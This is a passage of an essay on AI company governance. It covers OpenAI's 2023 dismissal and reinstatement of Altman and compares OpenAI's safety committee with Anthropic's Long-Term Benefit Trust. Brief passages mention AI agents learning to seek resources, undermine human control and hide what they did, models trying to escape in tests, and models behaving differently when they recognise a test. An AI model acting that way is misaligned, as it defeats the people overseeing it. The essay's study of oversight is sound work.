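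The complaints about safety reviews matter most to the question of oversight, but they are harder to verify. Toner said in the same podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to a Particle.news summary, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model had to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Musk's lawyer contended that this model, GPT-4 Turbo, had been released without any review. Sutskever had believed Murati's account and included the matter in a memo to the directors, but under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had opposed it.

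According to Fortune (2024), Toner explained in the podcast that the board waited so long because Altman always had a plausible excuse. The directors eventually learned more by bypassing him. Toner testified that this began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. Zeff's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (2024) recounts from her podcast interview that two executives brought allegations to the board in October 2023. The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to gathering the evidence over about a year.

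Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to put an end to the discussions. These fears kept the inquiry narrow. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people they concerned, and when the lawyers asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo named colleagues the directors could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He told the lawyers he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

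By November the directors had a great deal of material, much of it from a single witness, though that does not mean the accusations were false. Murati repeated the central one under oath, testifying that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. McCauley gave a similar account of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. Altman denies that he meant to deceive anyone. The testimony is stronger evidence that he gave people contradictory accounts than that he intended to mislead them. But the directors did not need to prove intent, because they could not oversee the company if they could no longer rely on what its chief executive told them, whatever the reason.

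### From dismissal to reinstatement

The directors told Altman of his dismissal in a video meeting on the Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest. Altman testified that he was completely shocked. Lopatto (2026) reports that he claimed to have warned the directors against announcing the news in a blog post, called it a terrible way to carry out the decision, and been told it was too late to stop. In the announcement, the directors said that a review had found him lacking in candour with the board, which no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples.

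The directors had not secured the loyalty even of Murati, whom they made interim chief executive. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she was also in touch with him about a possible return, according to a summary of the trial documents in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied that they were "very bad".

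Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these details from *The New Yorker* and contrasts them with Altman's claim that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought it. McCauley testified about reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". The directors had explained almost nothing in public, so they had little with which to counter this account. On one tense call, they pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told *The New Yorker* that he did not recall saying it.

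At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered the remark and disagreed with it. The remark followed from the charter, under which the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the survival of a business, though it sounds reckless. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports Toner's account that she was responding to intimidation by an OpenAI lawyer. Fortune (2023) reports her complaint that the company was trying to make her restore Altman. The remark was unlikely to win over employees worried about their jobs.

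According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was unsure which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea and recalled the other directors as far more open to it, but the talks were very brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If he remembers correctly, the board was looking for new leadership a day or two after removing OpenAI's chief executive.

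More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly backed Altman, and the company, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had offered him the leadership of a new AI research team. The offer made the threat believable because hundreds of researchers could leave together and keep working under Altman. Some might have lost their nerve if leaving had meant unemployment. Zilis remembered Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", and took this to mean complete control.

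Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. They were waiting for a chance to sell some of their shares, and the collapse of the company would have ruined the sale. Nobody can tell how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many to protect their savings, and how many because everyone around them had signed. Whatever their reasons, the board controlled a company whose employees, its most valuable asset, were about to leave.

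On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The old board lost almost entirely, but Altman returned without his board seat and the new directors commissioned an outside investigation into what had happened. He got the seat back less than four months later, when the investigation ended.

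### What WilmerHale found

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had thought that removing him would ease management problems and not destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry, and offered Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

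WilmerHale also concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". On these findings, the directors could lawfully have kept him or fired him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went further and took the findings to mean that the board should not have fired him. The firm also found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's reasons. This is evidence that the directors were honest about their motives, but it does not settle whether Altman had been dishonest with them.

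The finding on safety is easy to overstate. It fits Toner's statement, a few weeks after the dismissal, that the cause was a lack of trust and not AI safety. The board had not fallen out with management over a model it had studied and judged dangerous. But some of the alleged lack of candour was about safety reviews, and a board that receives false reports about those reviews has a safety problem even if every released model is harmless. Toner made a similar connection at the trial, where she described OpenAI's nonprofit mission and safety as "deeply related", according to Courthouse News.

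The summary does not explain where the loss of trust came from. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected in 2024 that OpenAI had not shared the full report inside or outside the company and had not said how the firm reached its conclusion about removal. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. The committee that received the findings was part of a board formed in the settlement that brought Altman back, so it had reason to prefer a conclusion that let the company move on. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he had been too far from the investigation to assess it. Other witnesses support the findings about the board's haste, but the judgement on Altman's conduct is much harder to assess without the documents.

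### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

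Musk's case failed because of the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, which was three years here. The jury found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Field (2026) explains that two claims were brought too late and a third failed as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

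Fortune (2026) points out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict also did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. The verdict for OpenAI therefore neither discredits Toner's and McCauley's testimony nor makes it a court finding.

### The four conditions in this case

The board lacked information for years. Its outside members learned of the company's most important product launch from social media, and by their account they received unreliable reports about safety reviews. By the autumn of 2023, insiders had supplied enough of the missing information for the board to reach a decision, but it was still badly informed about how the staff, Murati and Microsoft would react.

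Technical understanding seems to have played little part in the outcome. The directors had to decide whether they could believe their chief executive, and they could do that without knowing how a neural network works. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point at the trial as an expert witness for Musk. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled people about it, even if the model proved safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he did not need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that its allegations were true, but his distinction between knowing the technology and knowing a board's responsibilities does not depend on either fact.

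The case is still a weak test of technical expertise, because it shows that a board with a leading researcher among its members can lose, but not how the same directors would have handled an ambiguous test result. Toner thinks expertise has limits here. In her deposition she said making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, and described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that even the cleverest researchers understand these systems poorly, a problem an extra professor on the board would have shared.

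The directors had the will to dismiss Altman but not to stay united afterward. Sutskever waited a year for a majority, voted to dismiss Altman, and then signed the letter demanding his return. Murati testified that she wanted Altman back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", although she also said that the problems with him continued after he returned. Neither gave up their criticisms of him, but they seem to have decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping him. Their retreat is therefore evidence of the board's weak position as much as of any lack of courage.

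Power was the condition the board most plainly lacked. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their legal authority. In the economists' terms, they had formal authority, but real authority lay with employees who were free to leave and an investor ready to hire them. The board's decision took effect on Friday and was reversed by Tuesday.

Toner has since put more weight on competition between companies. In her podcast interview she attributed the board's ignorance to Altman's dishonesty. In the SRF interview she said the surprise launch of ChatGPT showed how quickly companies make decisions under competitive pressure. In September 2026 she said that OpenAI and its rivals were all racing each other, and asked whether the public could trust any company with a competitor close behind, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Both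 explanations may be true. But if speed was a large part of the cause, a more honest chief executive might also have kept the board poorly informed, and dismissing Altman would have solved less than the directors hoped. She now wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and to admit independent testers, which are both mainly demands for information.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

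A rival explanation is that the board had enough power but wasted it because it lacked the skill to govern well. Critics on opposite sides of the dispute agree on much of this. Sutskever called the process rushed and said the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Murati, who had helped to build the case, said the directors had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about their reasons. WilmerHale also found that the board had rushed, and Altman said as much at the time.

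OpenAI's governance changes in March 2024 also fit this explanation. The company appointed directors who had led large organisations, including a former general counsel of Sony. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for staff. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. The changes therefore added governance skill and a channel for information, but the board may have lost some safety expertise.

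A more experienced board could have done several things differently.

- It could have hired an outside lawyer to interview Murati and the other executives, so that its case did not rest on screenshots and secondhand stories.
- It could have prepared a public explanation with two or three examples that employees could check.
- It could have found a successor who was committed to staying, and asked Murati directly whether she would support the decision if the staff rebelled.
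- It could have spoken to Microsoft beforehand, and found a way to reassure employees that the share sale would go ahead.
- It could have started with a smaller step, such as suspending Altman during an independent inquiry. Staff would have found it harder to revolt against an inquiry than against a dismissal.

Almost all of these steps would have let more people know about the plan. Sutskever expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard of them, and Altman was already trying to remove Toner from the board. Advance notice might have won the directors allies, or it might have let Altman spend the same weekend making phone calls while he was still chief executive and perhaps had the votes to stay. Telling Microsoft would have been especially risky because it might have warned him. The directors acted hastily partly because they were inexperienced and partly because they faced a real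 threat.

Murati and Sutskever provide a partial test of whether a fuller explanation would have been enough. They knew the evidence better than anyone, and both ended up supporting Altman's return. Sutskever did so even though he had written 52 pages of complaints, so a better blog post would probably not have persuaded 750 employees with shares to sell. But both changed course only after the company had begun to collapse, and Murati objected to the process. If the board had handled the dismissal carefully, it might have kept their support, and as interim chief executive and chief scientist they could have persuaded others to wait.

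Timing probably mattered more than the wording of any announcement. Each employee's choice depended on what the others would do. Someone who would have stayed at a functioning OpenAI had good reason to leave if most colleagues were leaving, so the first day or two mattered far more than the rest of the week. On that Friday the board had no detailed case to publish, no dependable successor, and no agreement with its largest investor, which then made the rival offer.

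Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances considerably, and a suspension with an inquiry looks like its best option. But neither could have stopped Microsoft from making an offer or forced anyone to stay. Governance skill mattered so much because the board's real authority was weak. If the staff had been harder to poach, the same four directors might have handled the dismissal just as clumsily and faced little more than a week of bad press.

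## Boards and trusts compared: expertise, access to information and legal powers

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 included a leading AI researcher and had the legal right to dismiss him. But they knew too little about their own company, and their decision was reversed after four days. Since then, OpenAI has reorganised under conditions set by two state attorneys general, and Anthropic has given a trust the power to choose most of its directors. But the overseers with the clearest right to information are not those who know most about AI, and they have no direct say over model releases.

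| Overseer | What members know | What they may see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Mostly people who also sit on the company's board | What they hear as directors of the company | Appoint and remove every director of the company |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Machine learning (Zico Kolter) and AI alignment (Paul Christiano) | Reports it demands from management; Christiano also observes the company's board | Order safety changes, up to halting a release |
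| Anthropic's board | Running large companies, government and, through the founders, AI | Records open to any director | Choose and dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Global health, national security, economics and physics | Whatever is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, with exceptions | Elect and remove four of seven directors |
| Boards over Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Varies; no separate guardians of a safety mission | Records open to any director | Ordinary board powers, under a dominant founder at Meta and xAI |

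Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It is a narrower field than machine learning and the one most concerned with models that deceive their testers or escape control.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI changed its ownership structure in a recapitalisation in October 2025. This left the Foundation with 26% of the business, Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation's control rests on its right to choose the company's directors, so it does not depend on the size of that stake.

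California's attorney general agreed not to object to the change, on the conditions in the memorandum, which let the SSC order changes to safety procedures and halt a release. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants, with little control over the business.

Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. These directors should hear of product plans at board meetings, while directors of a separate charity might discover them on social media, as Helen Toner did with ChatGPT. But the overlap weakens their independence. Aprill says that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest of its own, since every $100 billion added to the company's value adds $26 billion to the charity's.

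OpenAI has kept two members of the SSC somewhat separate from the business. Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is a Foundation director and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the company's directors hear without sharing responsibility for its profits. This is a sensible way to handle the trade-off in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, though management can still choose what to tell the board when an observer is present.

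Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and few people have thought longer about how AI might escape human control. When he joined OpenAI's board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He called the numbers subjective and did not claim to have a model behind them.

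He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that each improvement would then supply more and better automated researchers to make the next one. If that loop is strong enough, he thinks, the first six months of full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he thinks could teach the agents to seek resources, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He cites recent incidents as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical.

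Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that companies could slow development where necessary. A director with these views is unlikely to treat "below the threshold" as "safe", or to approve a release because a rival is close behind. His appointment therefore adds to the committee's willingness to act as well as its understanding. He also warned against treating the appointment as an endorsement, and wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a fair standard for his committee too, since he is only one of its members and outsiders can't see how it votes.

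Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has the opposite worry, that OpenAI's directors could again do great damage to investors. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, an article for Fortune, that they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He does not expect such damage soon, because the present directors are friendly to Altman, but he thinks a structure that has to last for decades should not rely on that. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board himself, which simplifies the history, because the first new directors were chosen as part of a settlement with the board that had dismissed him. Still, Fried and the people who want tougher oversight agree that the Foundation's legal powers are large and that its directors currently seem unlikely to use them against management.

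The powers may not be permanent either. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list on the stock market at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He is less troubled that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. If he is right on both counts, the SSC's power depends heavily on how firmly the two attorneys general hold to their conditions.

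### How Anthropic's trustees choose directors

Anthropic's founders designed their governance structure before they needed it. Anthropic gave an economic reason for the Trust when it announced it in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its actions affect them, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. Directors whom only shareholders can elect or sue will therefore tend to neglect the public. To address this, Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", which votes in board elections but has almost no money at stake.

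Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, describe it as a purpose trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its trustees pursue the company's own purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, whereas trustees ordinarily manage property for particular people. They serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and trustees have since elected their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

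The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, later two, and then three. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who pieced the history together on an online forum. About five weeks later one of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, which by Kingston's count left three Trust appointees and three other directors. Kingston also thinks Anthropic probably counted its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, among the Trust's appointees. If he is right, the Trust's majority depended on a member of the management it was meant to check.

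Under the prospectus, the trustees hold one special share, Class T, which lets them elect four of the seven directors. The share has no economic rights and no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders also have a special share. Their Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of that vote.

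The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% share of the vote, with one vote each, so four of the seven can control it. If they can't agree, their share is split in the same proportion as the Class A vote, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. The founders lose their share of the vote if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. They don't need to own much of the company to keep it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders. Lichtenberg equates 847 million shares with about 5% of the company, so they own roughly a tenth of it, and they have promised to give away 80% of their equity.

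Anthropic's board is therefore well protected from investors who want faster profits, but less so from the founders. The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which do not require such companies to have an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

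The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and a former director of Facebook and Microsoft. The Trust picked him for his leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society, its chair said in TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*. These directors have plenty of the governance skill that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. A drug company's chief executive also has experience of holding back a product until the tests are good enough. But neither member of the committee is an AI specialist, whereas OpenAI's SSC has two.

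### What the trustees may ask for

The trustees have an unusually broad right to information. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort or expense that is clearly unreasonable and clearly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation.

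If the trustees asked for the full logs of a test in which a model tried to escape, Anthropic could withhold the parts that contain a customer's data. It could not easily refuse the rest as too expensive, because the cost would have to be far out of proportion to the logs' usefulness. This right is strong on paper, but Morley and colleagues do not name anyone who would settle a dispute about it, and a trustee who went to court would probably not get an answer until after the launch.

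A right to request information is also most useful to people who know what information exists. An alignment researcher would ask whether the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. Someone from another field might ask for the safety report, read it carefully, and never learn that anyone had made this comparison. The word "resources" may help, because it could presumably cover the cost of an independent adviser with the expertise the trustees lack, although they would first have to notice that they lacked it.

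Anthropic's safety framework has at times also promised to give the trustees test results and regular reports without their having to ask. The people who drafted the trustees' right explained it in public, but the resolution behind the SSC's power to demand reports is unpublished, which makes the two harder to compare.

### Who the trustees were, and who they are now

Two of the five original trustees, Christiano and Jason Matheny, worked on AI risk or close to it. Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl ran the development charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

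Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Bahl and Robinson later completed their terms, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, took a seat. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* quotes Shah on the need for leaders who understand geopolitics, law and governance. In the summer of 2026 Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. By late October Cuéllar had left, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined, and one seat was empty. Shah was the only one of the original five members still serving.

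Anthropic describes the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present four cover the last three well. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston observed that foreign policy and economic disruption seemed well represented, but loss of control and alignment less so. He also noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of human extinction from superhuman AI, so there is some concern about the risk among the trustees. Stubbs adds scientific training: he helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. He can certainly follow an argument about error rates, but unlike Christiano, he has not spent his career on how neural networks go wrong.

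The best-known alignment researcher ever to serve on Anthropic's Trust now helps to oversee its main rival. He left the Trust for a job in government, and nothing suggests that Anthropic pushed him out. But in more than two years the trustees have not replaced him with a comparable specialist, even though the company hires many of them. This may be partly because trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic. That condition makes the Trust independent, but it also rules out many of the people who understand the company's models best.

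A trustee who takes several months to learn how a frontier company works has used up a large part of a one-year term. Trustees can serve again, as Shah has, but in October 2026 two of the four had served for less than six months. These two were also the only trustees from scientific or academic careers, so the Trust would presumably rely on them for its more technical judgements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems an accurate description of its members, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the Trust is for. An economist and a foreign-policy specialist may be good at choosing sensible directors, but they will need help if they are also expected to notice that a risk report has left something out.

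### The charge that the Trust is powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, has argued that the Trust may have little power to do anything shareholders dislike. Anthropic had said from the start that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experiment and said the required majority would rise with time, but it had not published the agreement that sets out the terms. Stein-Perlman reasoned that shareholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew of it would avoid provoking them.

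He then obtained the company's charter from Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter was somewhat reassuring because, apart from the shareholders' vote, any change to it that affected the Trust needed the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, so any two could block a change. If Anthropic has kept this rule, the four directors whom the trustees choose can easily defend the Trust against such changes if they want to.

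Stein-Perlman remained concerned about the separate trust agreement because he could not see it. He worried in particular about a provision that lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake, enforce the agreement. Someone independent told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules, which he reported as good news he had not verified. Even if this is true, the company and its investors have the right to hold the trustees to their duty, but the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists, does not.

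The listing has since addressed part of this criticism. A public filing now sets out the Trust's four seats, and the founders' shares do not let them vote on those seats. But the Trust can still be overridden, though the people who can do so seem to have changed. In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust and remove its directors. In October Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the employees' support. The filing also creates Class E shares for employees other than the founders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, these shares have no economic rights and carry votes on limited matters. Those matters probably include overruling the Trust.

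If Mowshowitz is right, this change matters more than the exact percentage. Outside investors could use an override to protect their money from the trustees, but founders and employees could use it to remove the people who oversee them. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would not need such a threat because they would have a vote.

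One advantage of this arrangement is that the founders can't act alone, so employees who care about the company's mission could protect the Trust by refusing to support them. Many employees joined Anthropic because of that mission, but they also own shares, now publicly traded, whose price could fall sharply if the directors chosen by the trustees delayed an important model. A trustee considering a confrontation has to guess how these employees would vote.

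### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a kill switch

Fried thinks an override makes Anthropic's structure the better one. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, wrote the paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk". The story behind the name shows how the guardians of a company's mission can lose even with firm legal rights.

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever. Unilever lost more than $20 billion of its market value over the following months, though other factors may have contributed. In 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories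 it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the group.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he stayed. He argues that Anthropic's guardians, knowing that investors can dismiss them, will back off before a dispute reaches that point because "they don't want to be thrown out". In his view, they can influence the company's direction but can't push too hard. He adds that the arrangement still slows down a fast-moving business and has not yet been tested.

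His argument is good if the worry is a rash guardian, but the same reasoning counts against a kill switch when the worry is a dangerous release. Anthropic built the Trust for cases in which a decision pays investors and employees well but endangers everyone else. In those cases, the people who can override the trustees have the strongest reason to do so, and the trustees have the strongest reason to expect it. A kill switch that keeps guardians reasonable at an ice cream company may also deter trustees from speaking up about a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter have only three companies to reason from, and at none of them did guardians have good evidence of a danger to the public and try to act on it.

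The paper also notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both took part in the 2023 crisis, later founded AI companies without guardians. They may have concluded that such bodies don't work, or their investors, who had watched OpenAI almost collapse over a weekend, may have refused to accept one.

### What it would take to stop a release

Suppose staff at each company find a serious flaw in a model ten days before launch, and management wants to release it anyway.

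At OpenAI, staff write up the finding, the SSC learns of it, and the committee meets and orders a halt. If management released the model anyway, it would breach an agreement with California's attorney general, who could go to court. The process has few steps, and the committee has members who can judge the finding. But it could fail at the first step, because Kolter and Christiano can't object to a result that never reaches them. Management also may not have to wait for their approval.

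At Anthropic, the trustees have no vote on the release. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that they "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even once they had elected a majority of the board (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). They would have to learn of the finding and then persuade the directors to act. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove up to four of them and elect others, who would need time to read the file before instructing management. Gioino reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the board, so four votes might not be enough. Meanwhile, the founders could begin to canvass the employees.

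All this could hardly happen in ten days, and Anthropic did not intend it to. It said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions and expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about powerful AI. The Trust's main influence comes earlier, when it decides what kind of person sits on the board. For a release next week, the safety and risk committee therefore matters more than the Trust, as does how Narasimhan and Liddell interpret the technical evidence.

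Directors' resolve may also be tested. Mowshowitz finds that the central business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Christiano thinks this process could lead to a loss of control. Anthropic also tells investors that its mission could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities. Directors could cite that warning to justify slowing down, or the business plan to justify continuing.

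### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to Fried and Reiter, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had guardians who could override investors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI therefore have no equivalent of the SSC or the Trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and xAI to Elon Musk's SpaceX, so the parent companies' directors also oversee search advertising or rockets. This leaves them less time for any one model, which shifts what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" towards the people who run the laboratory.

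Ordinary shareholders are a weak substitute for a board or trust. At Meta, activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists had enough information to see a problem, but Mark Zuckerberg's control of the votes presumably made it easy for the company to wait. SpaceX's recent share offering similarly concentrated power in Musk. Anthropic's founders also outvote public shareholders, but four of them have to agree, and they can't choose most of the directors.

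### Whether expertise or access is scarcer

Anthropic's trustees have the broadest right to information in the table but no alignment specialist to make full use of it, so the Trust lacks expertise more than access. OpenAI's SSC has the specialists and the power but depends on management for its information, so access is scarcer there.

Across the industry, access to information is probably harder to supply than expertise. OpenAI greatly improved its committee's expertise with one appointment. Anthropic could do the same now, because the Trust has an empty seat and its trustees can ask for resources to pay an adviser. Access requires either management's continuing cooperation or a right that somebody can enforce within days, and a committee can't secure either by recruiting experts. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no special body to which an expert could be added, and outside experts have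 to work with what the companies publish.

The embedded assessors whom Altman and Dario Amodei have promised to admit could help with both conditions, since they would have an evaluator's training and would be in the building when staff found something. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will admit them whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The assessors would have no veto, so Rosenbacke and colleagues' objection still applies.

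The objection that assessors lack legal power is much weaker if they report to somebody who has it. An assessor who reports directly to the SSC could tell Kolter and Christiano about a bad result on the day it appeared, and the committee already has the right to halt the release. At Anthropic, an assessor could tell the trustees which logs to request and explain what the logs meant. If assessors reported only to management, the overseers would have to wait for the official report to learn what the assessors had found.

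## Revised documents: how safety frameworks changed under pressure

An overseer who objects to a release needs a standard to judge it by. At a frontier AI company, that standard is usually the safety framework, which management drafts and can propose to change. If the company loosens the framework before a model falls short of it, the overseer may have no requirement left to enforce.

Old versions of these frameworks are public, so a reader can compare two versions and record each commitment the company added, loosened or removed. The reader can then check the company's stated reason for each change against the timing and the commercial setting. The wording is better evidence than later recollection because the company fixed it before anyone knew the outcome. But a company can ignore a commitment that stays on paper, or behave well after dropping one. The date of a revision is also a poor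 guide to when people decided on it, and a looser rule sometimes just corrects a bad one.

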